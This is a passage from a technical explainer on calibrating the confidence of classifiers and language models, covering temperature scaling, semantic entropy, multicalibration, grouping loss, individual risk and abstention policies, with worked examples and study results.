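| News articles in 20 categories | 8.02 | 3.60 | 5.52 | 4.11 | 9.10 |
| Reuters articles in 8 categories | 0.85 | 1.75 | 1.15 | 0.91 | 1.58 |

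Matrix scaling extends Platt scaling to many labels by computing each new score as a weighted sum of all the old scores, plus a constant. With 100 labels, it has 10,100 parameters. Guo and colleagues fitted these on only 5,000 images, and calibration became much worse. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 labels, the fitting failed to converge.

Temperature scaling, which has a single parameter, was the best or close to the best method on most of the image collections. When Guo and colleagues allowed a separate temperature for each label, the fitted values were nearly equal, which suggests that these networks' overconfidence was fairly uniform. The example with 50 answers at 0.9 and 50 at 0.6 shows what happens when overconfidence is uneven. On the Reuters articles, where calibration was already good, most methods made it slightly worse.

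Guo and colleagues attribute the overconfidence to how the networks were trained. Once a network labels nearly all its training images correctly, it can lower its training loss further only by becoming more confident. Its log loss on new images then starts to rise. On CIFAR-100, the test error still fell from 29% to 27% during this stage, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would keep training. Deeper and wider networks had higher calibration errors, as did networks trained with a weaker penalty on large weights, though Guo and colleagues don't claim these features caused the problem.

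A temperature that works on one kind of input may fail on another. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) cites a large comparison from 2019 in which accuracy and calibration both got worse when the test inputs differed from the training data. A developer could fit the temperature on sharp photographs and still get overconfident predictions on blurred ones.

### Giving an entropy a probability

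Scores such as semantic entropy have no natural reading as a frequency, but the same methods can convert them. Platt scaling, for example, can use the entropy u in place of the logit and predict errors instead of right answers:

estimated risk = 1 / (1 + e^−(au + b))

Histogram binning makes the step easier to see. Suppose a developer has 300 held-out answers with their semantic entropies and verdicts:

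| Semantic entropy (nats) | Answers | Wrong | Estimated risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | 100 | 8 | 0.08 |
| 0.3 to 1.0 | 100 | 25 | 0.25 |
| Above 1.0 | 100 | 55 | 0.55 |

A new answer with an entropy of 0.61 then gets an estimated risk of 0.25. The model that gave "Sydney" almost all the probability had an entropy of 0.10, so its answer gets 0.08. That is four times the 0.02 calculated from the model's own distribution, because the held-out verdicts include other low-entropy mistakes.

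Dividing the entropy by its largest possible value, which is ln 10, or 2.30, for ten samples, does not give a probability of error. The result looks like one because it lies between 0 and 1; an entropy of 0.10, for example, becomes 0.04. But the calculation uses no verdicts on whether answers are correct, so the result would match an error rate only by chance.

A fitted conversion applies only to the conditions in which the developer collected the verdicts. If the developer changes the sampling temperature or the number of samples, the same model will produce different entropies for the same questions, and the old table will give the wrong risks. A stricter correctness function would leave the entropies unchanged but raise the error rate in every row.

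Isotonic regression and Platt scaling assume that the risk of error only rises or only falls as the score increases. Binning doesn't assume this, so it can also be used when errors are most common at middle scores, provided each bin has enough answers.

### Calibration of tokens, strings and meanings

A language model has probabilities at several levels, and good calibration at one doesn't guarantee it at another.

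| Level | What the probability describes | Condition for calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Next token | The next word or piece of a word | Tokens given 0.8 come next in 80% of cases |
| Whole string | One exact wording | Strings given 0.8 match the reference text in 80% of cases |
| Meaning | All wordings of one answer together | Meanings given 0.8 are right in 80% of cases |

In the earlier example from Kuhn and colleagues, the string "Paris" has a probability of 0.5 and its meaning has a probability of 0.9. Both probabilities could be calibrated, because they predict different things. The string probability predicts how often a reference text would use that exact wording, which users seldom want to know.

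Next-token calibration can hide overconfidence about the words that matter. Take all the tokens to which a model gives a probability of 0.9, and suppose one in ten is a name and the rest are routine words. If the names are right 70% of the time and the routine words 92.2% of the time, the average is 90%, so the model looks perfectly calibrated on these tokens even though it is badly overconfident about names. This can't happen in a multiple-choice test where the whole answer is one letter, because calibration on the token is then the same as calibration on the answer.

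Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, treat these levels as versions of one idea. They choose a function that sorts every possible answer into classes, then ask whether the model's total probability for its most likely class matches how often that class is right. If the function groups answers by meaning, they call such a match semantic calibration.

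The prompt contained five solved examples, and the model generated 50 answers to each question at a temperature of 1. A program extracted the final result from most of the mathematics answers, and a second language model reduced each of the remaining answers to a short standard form. The confidence was the share of samples with the most common meaning, and the answer counted as right if that meaning matched the reference answer.

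More than 650 experiments tested models from the Qwen, Gemini, Mistral and Llama families, with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters. The questions came from two mathematics collections, TriviaQA, and SimpleQA, which contains factual questions chosen because OpenAI's models often got them wrong. Nearly all the base models, which have learned only to predict text, were well calibrated over meanings when they answered directly, with little difference between answers of a few words and full sentences. Models with a billion parameters or fewer were about as well calibrated as the largest, although they got many more questions wrong. A small model can be calibrated by having low confidence in its many wrong answers.

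### Why calibration over meanings arises

Base models are trained to minimise log loss on the next token, with no separate objective for meanings. Nakkiran and colleagues explain the result through a link between calibration and log loss. Suppose that when a model gives its most probable meaning a total probability of 0.7 across all its wordings, that meaning is right only 60% of the time. The model could then lower its loss by making each of those wordings slightly less likely.

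The size of the gain follows from a short calculation. Multiply the probability of every string in the favourite class by e^τ and rescale so that the total is 1 again. If the class has a confidence of c and an accuracy of A, the average log loss changes by

change in loss = ln(1 − c + c·e^τ) − τA

At τ = 0, the slope of the loss is c − A, the confidence minus the accuracy. A slightly negative τ therefore lowers the loss if confidence exceeds accuracy, and a slightly positive τ lowers it if accuracy exceeds confidence. If the two are equal, no adjustment helps. For c = 0.7 and A = 0.6, the best value is τ = −0.44, which moves the confidence to 0.6 and lowers the loss by about 0.023 nats per answer.

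Nakkiran and colleagues prove this equivalence in general. A model is perfectly calibrated over a set of classes exactly when no adjustment of this kind, applied according to the model's confidence, can lower its loss. Their explanation then needs two further steps, for which they have proofs only of weaker versions:

1. Training finds any improvement that is easy for the model to learn.
2. The adjustment is easy to learn if the model can predict, before it writes anything, how likely its answer is to have each meaning.

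The second step matters because a language model can only change the probabilities of tokens. To make "Paris" answers less likely as a group, it may have to change the probabilities for the first word, before the city's name appears. To do this, the model only needs to predict its own likely answer, not the correct one.

Researchers tested the idea by adding a small set of trainable weights to Qwen2.5 base models and training them to predict each model's distribution of final answers from the question alone. Models that learned this task well were also better calibrated on school mathematics problems. The test doesn't require knowing the correct answers, so in principle a developer could use it to predict where calibration will fail. But the experiment covered one model family and one collection of problems, and a correlation across a few models and answer styles can't establish what causes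 good calibration.

The explanation also depends on the questions resembling the training text. Nakkiran and colleagues expect it to fail on TruthfulQA, where common misconceptions make the model's usual sources unreliable. Even where the explanation holds, the model can be confidently wrong about individual facts. Among answers to which a calibrated model assigns a probability of 0.98, about two in every hundred are wrong, and "Sydney" could be one of them.

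The same account may explain why image classifiers behave differently. Nakkiran and colleagues note that developers of language models watch the loss on held-out text and stop training before it rises. Developers of image classifiers often watch the error rate instead and keep training while the held-out loss rises, as happened in the CIFAR-100 experiment. Both kinds of model are trained to minimize log loss, but only the language models stay near its minimum on new data.

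### The effects of post-training and reasoning

Once a base model can predict text, developers usually train it further to follow instructions and solve problems. Some of this post-training uses example answers and log loss, so the argument above still applies. But reinforcement learning rewards answers that people prefer or that a program marks as correct, which can make the model overconfident.

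Suppose that, given the evidence in the training data, answer A is right with probability 0.7 and answer B with probability 0.3. A model that samples them in those proportions is right 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. A model that always outputs A is right 70% of the time, so it gets more reward. But its samples all agree, so its confidence over meanings is 1.

In the experiments, many of the models with post-training were indeed miscalibrated, usually through overconfidence. The clearest comparison uses three versions of Mistral 7B:

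| Version | Further training | Calibration over meanings |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | None | Good |
| Supervised version | Example answers, with log loss | Fairly good |
| Preference-trained version | Example answers, then direct preference optimisation | Much worse |

Direct preference optimisation raises the probability of answers that people or models preferred, relative to the answers they rejected, and its loss isn't a proper scoring rule. The comparison keeps the underlying model the same, so it is better evidence than a comparison of unrelated models, but it covers only one line of 7-billion-parameter models. Reinforcement learning doesn't have to damage calibration. Damani and colleagues included a Brier penalty in the reward, so a model does best by stating its confidence honestly.

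Base models were calibrated when they answered mathematics problems at once, but underconfident when they reasoned step by step. With such reasoning, the most common of 50 sampled answers to a school mathematics problem was almost always right, but it often made up only a modest share of the samples. Nakkiran and colleagues expected calibration to fail here because a model can't predict its final answer before it has worked through the problem.

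Whether this counts as underconfidence depends on which answer the system returns. If 60% of the samples agree on the right result and the rest contain scattered mistakes, a confidence of 0.6 is far too low for a system that takes a vote and returns the majority answer. But if the system returns one random sample, that sample has exactly a 0.6 chance of being right.

Earlier studies found that calibration on multiple-choice tests improved with model size. Nakkiran and colleagues found no such trend when they measured calibration on the meanings of answers. Among base models that answered directly, accuracy had no visible relationship with calibration error.

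### Calibration figures for 2026

Many companies no longer reveal their models' token probabilities, so current comparisons often rely on the confidence that models state in words. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard ranks models on 2,500 very hard questions from specialists in dozens of subjects. Each model gives an answer and its confidence in it, and OpenAI's o3-mini compares the answer with the reference answer.

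The leaderboard's calibration error is a root mean square, which means that it squares each bin's gap, averages the squares and takes the square root. Large gaps therefore count for more than they do in ECE. For the 100 answers in the worked example, it would be 0.14 instead of 0.10. These were some of the results on 1 May 2026, in percent:

| Model | Developer | Accuracy | Calibration error | Sum |
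|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Google DeepMind | 46.4 | 51 | 97 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 44.3 | 38 | 82 |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 40.6 | 50 | 91 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 36.2 | 47 | 83 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot AI | 24.4 | 67 | 91 |
| GLM 4.5 | Z.ai | 8.3 | 79 | 87 |
| Nova Pro | Amazon | 4.4 | 80 | 84 |

The last column adds each model's accuracy and calibration error. This sum is an upper limit on the model's average confidence, because average confidence can't exceed accuracy by more than the calibration error. The sum is close to the average confidence if the model is overconfident by a similar amount at all confidence levels. The sums are high for both weak and strong models, and they don't fall as accuracy rises. The better models' lower calibration errors could therefore come mostly from answering more questions correctly, with little change in their stated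 confidence.

By September 2026, the most accurate model on the leaderboard had reached 54.8%, with a calibration error of 39. The lowest calibration error was 20, for a model with an accuracy of 46.5%, so that model's average confidence was at most about 67%.

On questions this hard, a model can lower its calibration error just by stating lower confidence. Scale AI compared the stated confidence of older OpenAI models with a random baseline. The calibration error for o3 was 34%, against 36% for the baseline, which was not a significant difference. It was 57% against 39% for o4-mini, and 83% against 45% for o1. o3's stated confidences were spread more evenly between 0 and 100, so their average was closer to its low accuracy. As with the constant 0.65, a low calibration error would not show that a model could pick out its right answers.

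The organisers' method of choosing exam questions also raises the errors. A question reached human reviewers only if several leading models failed it, or did no better than chance when it was multiple choice. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model answers 1,000 questions with 90% confidence and gets 900 right. On a test made from its 100 mistakes, it would have 90% confidence and no right answers. Newer models weren't part of that filter, but they probably share some of the older models' misconceptions. On the less selective test described earlier, GPT-5.6 Sol was overconfident by about 16 points, much less than most of the exam's figures suggest.

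## Whether a calibrated score describes one answer or only a group of answers

Suppose a model gives 200 answers a confidence of 0.8, and 160 of them are right. The confidence is calibrated, so it is tempting to conclude that each answer has a 20% risk of being wrong. But suppose also that half the questions are on familiar subjects and half on obscure ones:

| Subject | Answers | Right | Actual risk of error | Risk implied by the confidence |
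|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 100 | 95 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Obscure | 100 | 65 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Both | 200 | 160 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The 20% error rate is correct for the 200 answers as a group but misleading for each individual answer. Temperature scaling and similar methods can't fix this, because they give all answers with a confidence of 0.8 the same new confidence.

### Grouping loss

Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, show how to estimate the size of this fault, which is called grouping loss. Let S be the confidence, C the accuracy among all answers with that confidence, and Q the true probability of being right for one particular input. The Brier score is then the sum of three averages:

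| Part of the Brier score | Average of | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration loss | (S − C)² | 0 |
| Grouping loss | (C − Q)² | 0.0225 |
| Irreducible loss | Q(1 − Q) | 0.1375 |
| Total | | 0.16 |

Perez-Lebel and colleagues warn that people often mistake a calibrated confidence for the true probability for an individual input. They construct a classifier that is calibrated and always picks the best label, yet has the wrong confidence at every input. In another example, a calibrated cancer model assigns a risk of 0.6 to every patient in a group, although everyone in one subgroup has cancer and only 20% of the remaining patients do.

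Q is unknown, so nobody can calculate the grouping loss directly. But an evaluator can find a lower bound by dividing the answers that share a confidence into subgroups and comparing their accuracies. Dividing the 200 answers by subject gives a lower bound of 0.0225. Dividing them by whether the question has an even number of words would probably give about zero, so a low bound may only mean that the evaluator chose unhelpful subgroups.

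Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2024), in *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective*, found this problem in language models. They asked Mistral 7B for the birth dates of about 5,000 people and measured its confidence by how well its repeated answers agreed. Overall, confidence was close to accuracy. The match was worse for people with few links to their Wikipedia pages, and very poor for Indian and Chinese people. Yet the estimated grouping loss was only about 0.002, compared with a Brier score of 0.114. The estimate is a lower bound, and it is averaged over everyone, so large confidence errors for a small group hardly affect it.

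### Multicalibration

A developer who knows which groups matter can address this problem by requiring calibration within each group. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) call this multicalibration in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*. They were concerned about fairness, since a lender could give everyone in a poor community the same low probability of repaying a loan. That probability might be calibrated for the community as a whole but would harm members who were likely to repay.

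For a chosen collection of groups, a confidence is multicalibrated to within α if

|P(right, given confidence v and membership of group g) − v| ≤ α, for every group g and confidence v

The full definition allows some exceptions for confidence scores that few members of a group receive. Groups can overlap, so one question can belong to both "medicine" and "history".

Overlap prevents a developer from simply recalibrating each group once, because a correction for medicine may upset the calibration for history. The standard algorithm therefore makes one correction at a time:

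1. Round every confidence to a grid, such as multiples of 0.05.
2. For each combination of a group and a confidence, use labelled answers to find the gap between confidence and accuracy.
3. Pick the combination with the largest value of (share of all answers) × (gap)².
4. Change the confidence of those answers to their accuracy, rounded to the grid.
5. Repeat until the remaining error in every group is within the tolerance.

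In the example, the group of familiar answers and the group of obscure answers each have a value of 0.5 × 0.15² = 0.01125. Two corrections change their confidences to 0.95 and 0.65, respectively. Each correction lowers the Brier score by 0.01125, so together they lower it from 0.16 to 0.1375. A new answer goes through the same corrections in the same order, which requires knowing only its original confidence and which groups it belongs to.

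The cost is mainly in labelled data. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that a sufficient number of examples grows in proportion to

ln(number of groups) / (α^5.5 × γ^1.5)

where γ is the smallest group's share of the population. Going from 100 groups to 10,000 only doubles this number. Halving the smallest group's share multiplies it by about 2.8, and halving the tolerance α multiplies it by about 45. Computing time grows in proportion to the number of groups.

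Measuring an accuracy of 80% to within five percentage points takes about 256 answers. If a group makes up 5% of the data and its confidences are spread evenly over ten values, a random sample needs about 51,000 labelled answers to contain 256 from that group at one confidence value. But multicalibration barely reduces accuracy, and large corrections improve it.

### Multicalibrated confidence in language models

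Questions to a language model don't come sorted into groups, so in *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*, Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024) formed groups by clustering similar prompts, or by asking a language model yes-or-no questions such as whether a prompt involves mathematics. They tested four models on six collections of questions, mostly using a version of P(True) as the original confidence.

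The standard algorithm had a higher (worse) Brier score than histogram binning, which uses no groups, on all six collections. It overfitted because it based corrections on too few answers. Detommaso and colleagues changed it to correct larger sets at once, such as all of a group's answers with a confidence of at most 0.4. The new version also fits a curve instead of a constant and stops when the error on separate validation data no longer falls. It did better than histogram binning on five of the six collections, but never by much more than 0.005.

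They also measured calibration within the topics of MMLU, a collection of exam questions. The figures are average squared gaps between confidence and accuracy, so lower is better:

| Topic | Original | Histogram binning, no groups | Fitted curve, no groups | Improved multicalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 0.1263 | 0.0477 | 0.0096 | 0.0085 |
| Medicine | 0.0623 | 0.0547 | 0.0070 | 0.0064 |
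| Security | 0.1492 | 0.0329 | 0.0377 | 0.0237 |
| Religion | 0.0888 | 0.0330 | 0.0678 | 0.0643 |

Multicalibration looks much better than histogram binning for law and medicine, but a single curve fitted to all the answers did nearly as well in both subjects. Using groups made a clearer difference for security, and histogram binning did best for religion.

The choice of groups may matter more than the algorithm. In *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026) added groups based on the model's written reasoning, such as whether it considered several plausible answers. They first multicalibrated Qwen3-8B's confidence by topic alone. Computer-security answers with 70–80% confidence then seemed well calibrated, with an average confidence of 76.1% and an accuracy of 74.7%. But of these answers, those whose reasoning considered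 several possibilities were right only 50.0% of the time, while the other 53 were right 90.6% of the time.

Adding the reasoning groups lowered the Brier score by 4.5% to 15.0% on four collections, compared with topic groups alone. On MMLU, the score fell from 0.127 to 0.112. Fedorova and colleagues point out that extra groups don't always help, and that the labelled answers must represent the questions the model will answer. About five of the 53 better answers were still wrong, although they shared a topic, confidence range and reasoning style with the right ones.

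### Why no guarantee reaches every input

A developer could keep dividing such groups to try to reach a reliable risk for each input. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) explains why this fails without assumptions about the data. In its example, a doctor tells each patient a range for the expected fall in blood pressure. A guarantee that 95% of these ranges are right on average still allows every range for patients under 25 to be wrong.

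Patients would prefer a 95% guarantee for each individual, but earlier work proved that any method offering one for every possible distribution must give ranges of infinite expected width at almost every input. This is because a finite sample can't rule out an abrupt change in outcomes at one patient's exact combination of age, history and symptoms.

Barber and colleagues then tried a weaker requirement, 95% coverage in every subgroup that contains at least 10% of patients. A crude way to meet it is to demand 99.5% coverage overall. Even if all the errors fell on one tenth of the patients, only 5% of that tenth would get a wrong range. This makes the ranges much wider, but Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do much better. Useful guarantees are still possible for a limited family of groups, provided the family is simple enough for the amount of data.

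Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, proves a similar limit for labels with two values, such as right and wrong. Suppose every answer has a 0.8 chance of being right, and a developer wants an interval that contains this chance 90% of the time, whatever the distribution. By Barber's formula, the interval's average width is at least 0.75, however many labelled answers the developer has.

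If no question occurs twice, the data would look the same whether each question had an 80% chance of getting a right answer, or 80% of the questions were certain to get a right answer and the other 20% were certain to get a wrong one. In the second case the true probabilities are 1 and 0, so an interval that is valid in both cases must often include those values.

The theorem assumes that no single input has a positive probability. Questions in text can repeat, so a developer could check the most common ones individually. For new questions, the developer has to make an assumption, typically that similar inputs have similar risks. This may be reasonable for blood pressure, but "What is the capital of Austria?" and "What is the capital of Australia?" look almost identical, and a model can easily get the first right and the second wrong.

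### Whether one answer has a risk at all

A given answer to a factual question is either right or wrong, so the case in which each answer is certain to succeed or certain to fail is the real one. Taken literally, this means that the irreducible loss in the 200-answer example is zero and the grouping loss is the full 0.16. The only correct confidence would then be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

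In *On Individual Risk* (2014), the statistician Philip Dawid discusses the same difficulty with predictions about people and events. He cites President Obama's remark that it was "a 55/45 situation" whether Osama bin Laden was in the house that American troops raided. Bin Laden was there, but that is compatible with a probability of 55% or 95%. Similarly, one wrong answer doesn't refute a confidence of 0.8, since one in five such answers should be wrong.

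Confidence scores can be tested on groups of answers. If only 60 of 100 answers with a confidence of 0.8 are right, the shortfall from the expected 80 is five standard errors, too large to blame on chance if the errors are independent. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) makes the same point about models that predict a person's risk of death. Nobody can measure an individual probability, but a model must be wrong if its average prediction for a large group doesn't match the group's actual death rate.

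One reply is that the 20% was only a frequency within a group, known as a reference class. A frequency is easy to check, but every answer belongs to many classes. For an answer about an obscure medieval battle, the error rate might be 20% among answers with the same confidence, 35% among answers on obscure subjects, and 10% among answers on history. *From Statistical Knowledge Bases to Degrees of Belief* quotes the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's rule, which is to use the narrowest class with suitable statistics. The rule doesn't settle which class to use when "obscure" and "history" overlap and too few labelled answers belong to both. Dawid adds that a class defined by more and more facts about a person eventually contains only that person.

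On another view, the score is a degree of belief. A confidence of 0.8 means being willing to pay up to 80 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the answer is right. This makes sense even when the answer is already either right or wrong, because the belief depends on what the person knows. Someone who knows only the model's confidence can reasonably adopt 0.8, but should use 0.65 if they also know that the subject is obscure. The problem of choosing a reference class therefore remains, as the problem of choosing which information to use. *Reviving Frequentism* (2021) attributes to the philosopher Alan Hájek the argument that basically every interpretation of probability faces some version of this problem.

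Dawid favours treating probabilities as degrees of belief, but wants to test them against frequencies. A forecaster's average probability should match the observed frequency in every subset of cases that can be selected using the forecaster's own information. He shows that two forecasters who have the same information and pass all such tests must agree in the limit of infinitely many forecasts, though no method is guaranteed to pass. A forecaster with more information would have different correct probabilities, which average out to the less informed ones. For example, a group of cases given 0.8 might split into halves given 0.95 and 0.65. Dawid denies that there is any further "objective" individual risk for these numbers to estimate.

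One can also treat the score as a guide to action and leave the metaphysics aside. In *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, Höltgen (2026) argues that calibrated probabilities are useful because they let us predict how many events will happen, though not which ones. Someone deciding each day whether to carry an umbrella can therefore predict the total loss from following a given policy, even if the weather is fully determined in advance.

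Suppose that checking an answer costs $1 and catches any error, while an uncaught error costs $4. At a 20% risk of error, accepting an answer unchecked costs 80 cents on average, which is less than the cost of checking it. Accepting all 200 answers costs $160, as expected from the confidence. Someone who knew the subjects could reduce the total to $120 by checking the obscure answers for $100 and accepting the familiar ones, whose five errors cost $20.

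Höltgen's argument requires calibration within each set of cases with the same stakes. Suppose an error on a familiar subject costs $10, because more people rely on the answer, while one on an obscure subject still costs $4. A user who assumes a 20% risk of error for every answer will check the familiar answers and accept the obscure ones, expecting a total cost of $180. The actual cost is $240, more than the $200 it would cost to check everything. Checking the obscure answers and accepting the familiar ones would cost $150.

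## Answering only when the score is low enough

A user deciding whether to accept an answer or check it weighs the risk of an error against the drawbacks of avoiding one. A system can use the same comparison to decide when to abstain, which means giving no answer or passing the question to a person. In papers published in 1957 and 1970, C. K. Chow worked out the best abstention policy for classifiers.

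### Chow's rule

Suppose an error costs 1, a right answer costs nothing, and abstaining costs c. Answering costs R(x) on average, so the cheaper choice is to

answer if R(x) < c, and abstain if R(x) > c

If the two are equal, either choice will do. Abstaining on one input doesn't change the cost of any other, so making the cheaper choice on each input minimizes the total cost. If an error costs L instead of 1, the threshold becomes c/L. In the earlier example, a check cost $1 and an uncaught error cost $4, so the threshold is 0.25. The user should therefore check the obscure answers, which have a risk of 0.35, and accept the familiar ones, which have a risk of 0.05.

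Applying the rule only requires knowing whether the risk is above or below the threshold c. In *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2021) point out that when c is 0.2, the decision is the same whether the best label has a probability of 0.88 or 0.96. They use this to train classifiers that learn whether the probability exceeds 1 − c without estimating its value.

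The probability used in this rule must be the true one, however. In the earlier three-class example, the model gave its chosen label a probability of 0.7, but the label was right only 30% of the time. Suppose a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and abstaining has a loss of 0.4. The model answers because its probabilities imply an expected loss of 0.3, but the actual average loss is 0.7. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023), in *Predictor-Rejector Multi-Class Abstention*, warn that comparing a confidence with a threshold may fail when the predictor isn't calibrated. They train a separate function to decide when to abstain.

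### Coverage and selective risk

Users often can't put a price on abstaining. A hospital may be unable to say how many unanswered questions are as bad as one wrong dose. It can instead look at two quantities:

coverage = answers given / questions asked

selective risk = wrong answers given / answers given

Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, compare three goals that a user might have:

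| The user sets | The system aims for |
|---|---|
| The cost of abstaining | The lowest average cost |
| The highest acceptable selective risk | The highest coverage |
| The lowest acceptable coverage | The lowest selective risk |

They prove that one kind of policy is optimal for all three. The system answers when the pointwise risk is below a threshold and abstains when it is above. At the threshold, it may have to answer a random share of the inputs. This is also the best way to choose which of a fixed classifier's answers to accept, even if the classifier is poor, provided the policy uses that classifier's actual risk.

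The threshold depends on the goal. Suppose 60 of 100 questions have a risk of 0.02, another 20 have a risk of 0.20, and the last 20 have a risk of 0.50. If abstaining is one-tenth as bad as making an error, the system should answer only the first 60. But if the user wants as many answers as possible with a selective risk of at most 10%, it should answer the first 80, with 5.2 expected errors, and then seven of the last 20 at random. That makes 8.7 expected errors in 87 answers, or exactly 10%. A system can therefore meet a 10% limit on its overall error rate while giving some answers that have a 50% risk of being wrong.

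### When the order of the scores is enough

Since every goal leads to a threshold on R(x), a score that puts inputs in the same order as R(x) can replace it. Franc and colleagues show how to learn such a score from a classifier's losses on labelled examples. One of their methods predicts the loss directly, as DEUP does. What the user needs besides the ordering depends on the goal:

- To answer a fixed share of questions, such as 80%, the user needs only enough past scores to see which value 80% of them fall below. No answer has to be checked.
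- To limit the error rate, the user also needs checked answers, which show where the selective risk reaches the limit.
- To minimise cost, the user has to find where the risk crosses c. Checked answers can show this too if c is the same for every question. If an error costs more on some questions than on others, the threshold moves, and the user needs an actual probability of error for each answer.

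### The risk–coverage curve

The ten answers used earlier to calculate AUROC had errors at places 4, 8, 9 and 10, counting from the least uncertain. A system can give only the first answer, the first two, and so on:

| Answers given | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Selective risk | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.40 |

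The risk–coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage, and it doesn't have to rise steadily. In this example, a user who accepts an error rate of 15% can have seven answers, although giving only four would produce an error rate of 25%.

The area under the curve, AURC, is the average of the bottom row, 0.174. A perfect ordering would put the errors at places 7 to 10 and have an area of 0.113, which isn't zero because the model still gets four answers wrong. The excess area, E-AURC, is the difference between the two, 0.062. E-AURC is fairer for comparing models with different error rates.

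Errors among the most confident answers increase the area most, because they count at every later level of coverage. The error at place 4 contributes 0.110 to the area, while the other three errors together contribute 0.065. AUROC does not give early errors extra weight, since moving an error past one right answer changes AUROC by 1/24 anywhere in the list.

### How a good AUROC can hide confident errors

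Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, 200 of them wrong, and two scores rank them differently. Score A gives its lowest value, zero, to 300 right answers and 20 wrong ones. The other 500 right answers come next, followed by the other 180 wrong ones. Score B puts 735 right answers first, then all 200 wrong ones, then the last 65 right ones.

| | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.919 | 0.919 |
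| Lowest selective risk at any threshold | 2.4% | 0% |
| Coverage with a 2% limit on errors | 0% | 75% |

Scores A and B have the same AUROC. But with Score A, a user who can accept at most 2% errors has to discard every answer, because the 20 confident mistakes have some of the lowest scores and are among the first answers accepted at any threshold. With Score B, the same user can keep 750 answers.

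### Semantic entropy with and without a probe

Semantic entropy can fail in the same way as Score A, since it is zero when the model repeats the same mistake in every sample. Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters and whether a correctness probe helps in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*. They used four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and three sets of 1,000 questions: TriviaQA, BioASQ (biomedical research) and MedicalQA (medical exam questions without the answer options). An LLM judge marked one answer to each question, and the researchers calculated semantic entropy from ten further samples. The probe used the model's activations from before it began to answer to predict whether the answer would be right.

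Besides AUROC and E-AURC, they measured target calibration error, which tests whether a system keeps to a stated error rate:

1. Choose a target, such as 10%.
2. On a set of checked answers, find the highest threshold at which the selective risk is no more than 10%.
3. Apply that threshold to new answers and record the gap between their selective risk and 10%.
4. Repeat for targets from 5% to 30% and average the gaps.

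A system that aims for a 10% error rate has a gap of 0.06 whether it gets 16% or 4%, although most users would be pleased with 4%.

On TriviaQA, the better score depended on the model. The last two columns are AUROCs:

| Model | Accuracy | Semantic entropy | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 64.2% | 0.884 | 0.813 |
| Qwen3 4B | 52.3% | 0.844 | 0.888 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 55.6% | 0.752 | 0.752 |
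| Ministral 8B | 71.5% | 0.823 | 0.750 |

Each test used only 150 questions, and the AUROCs have standard errors of about 0.03 to 0.05, so the difference for Qwen could be due to chance. Many of Qwen's answers, both right and wrong, had an entropy of zero. The probe gave these answers a wide range of scores, often rating the wrong ones as riskier. Entropy and the probe's scores were only moderately correlated for every model (between 0.34 and 0.54), which suggests that each contains information the other lacks.

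Phillips and colleagues therefore combined them, using a logistic regression that takes both scores and returns one. These are averages over the four models:

| Questions | Measure | Semantic entropy | Probe | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | AUROC | 0.826 | 0.801 | 0.839 |
| | E-AURC | 0.094 | 0.103 | 0.078 |
| | Target calibration error | 0.084 | 0.061 | 0.053 |
| BioASQ | AUROC | 0.760 | 0.721 | 0.744 |
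| | E-AURC | 0.164 | 0.186 | 0.162 |
| | Target calibration error | 0.109 | 0.215 | 0.156 |
| MedicalQA | AUROC | 0.702 | 0.659 | 0.691 |
| | E-AURC | 0.206 | 0.236 | 0.224 |
| | Target calibration error | 0.411 | 0.491 | 0.494 |

Phillips and colleagues conclude that combining the probe with entropy generally improves on entropy alone. For semantic entropy, this is clearly true only on TriviaQA. Across the 12 pairs of a model and a question set, adding the probe to semantic entropy worsened AUROC (where higher is better) in seven, target calibration error (where lower is better) in seven and E-AURC (where lower is better) in five. The gains were more consistent for scores that take less compute. Adding the probe to the length-normalised negative log-likelihood raised its average AUROC on TriviaQA from 0.646 to 0.806, but the probe alone had 0.801, so nearly all of the improvement came from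 the probe.

Individual results vary a lot. For Gemma on TriviaQA, the combination cut target calibration error from 0.215 to 0.057. For Ministral on MedicalQA, where the probe was barely better than chance, the combination lowered AUROC from 0.772 to 0.628. The regression may have given the probe too much weight because it was fitted on the same questions used to train the probe, and a probe performs better on those than on new questions. Phillips and colleagues acknowledge this bias but consider it mild.

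For Ministral on BioASQ, a developer who chose a score by AUROC would have picked the worse one for selective prediction. Adding the probe to semantic entropy lowered AUROC from 0.811 to 0.791, but it improved the two measures for which lower is better, reducing E-AURC from 0.132 to 0.114 and target calibration error from 0.071 to 0.061. The entropy-based scores could not bring the error rate below 15% without discarding nearly all the answers, but the combined scores could.

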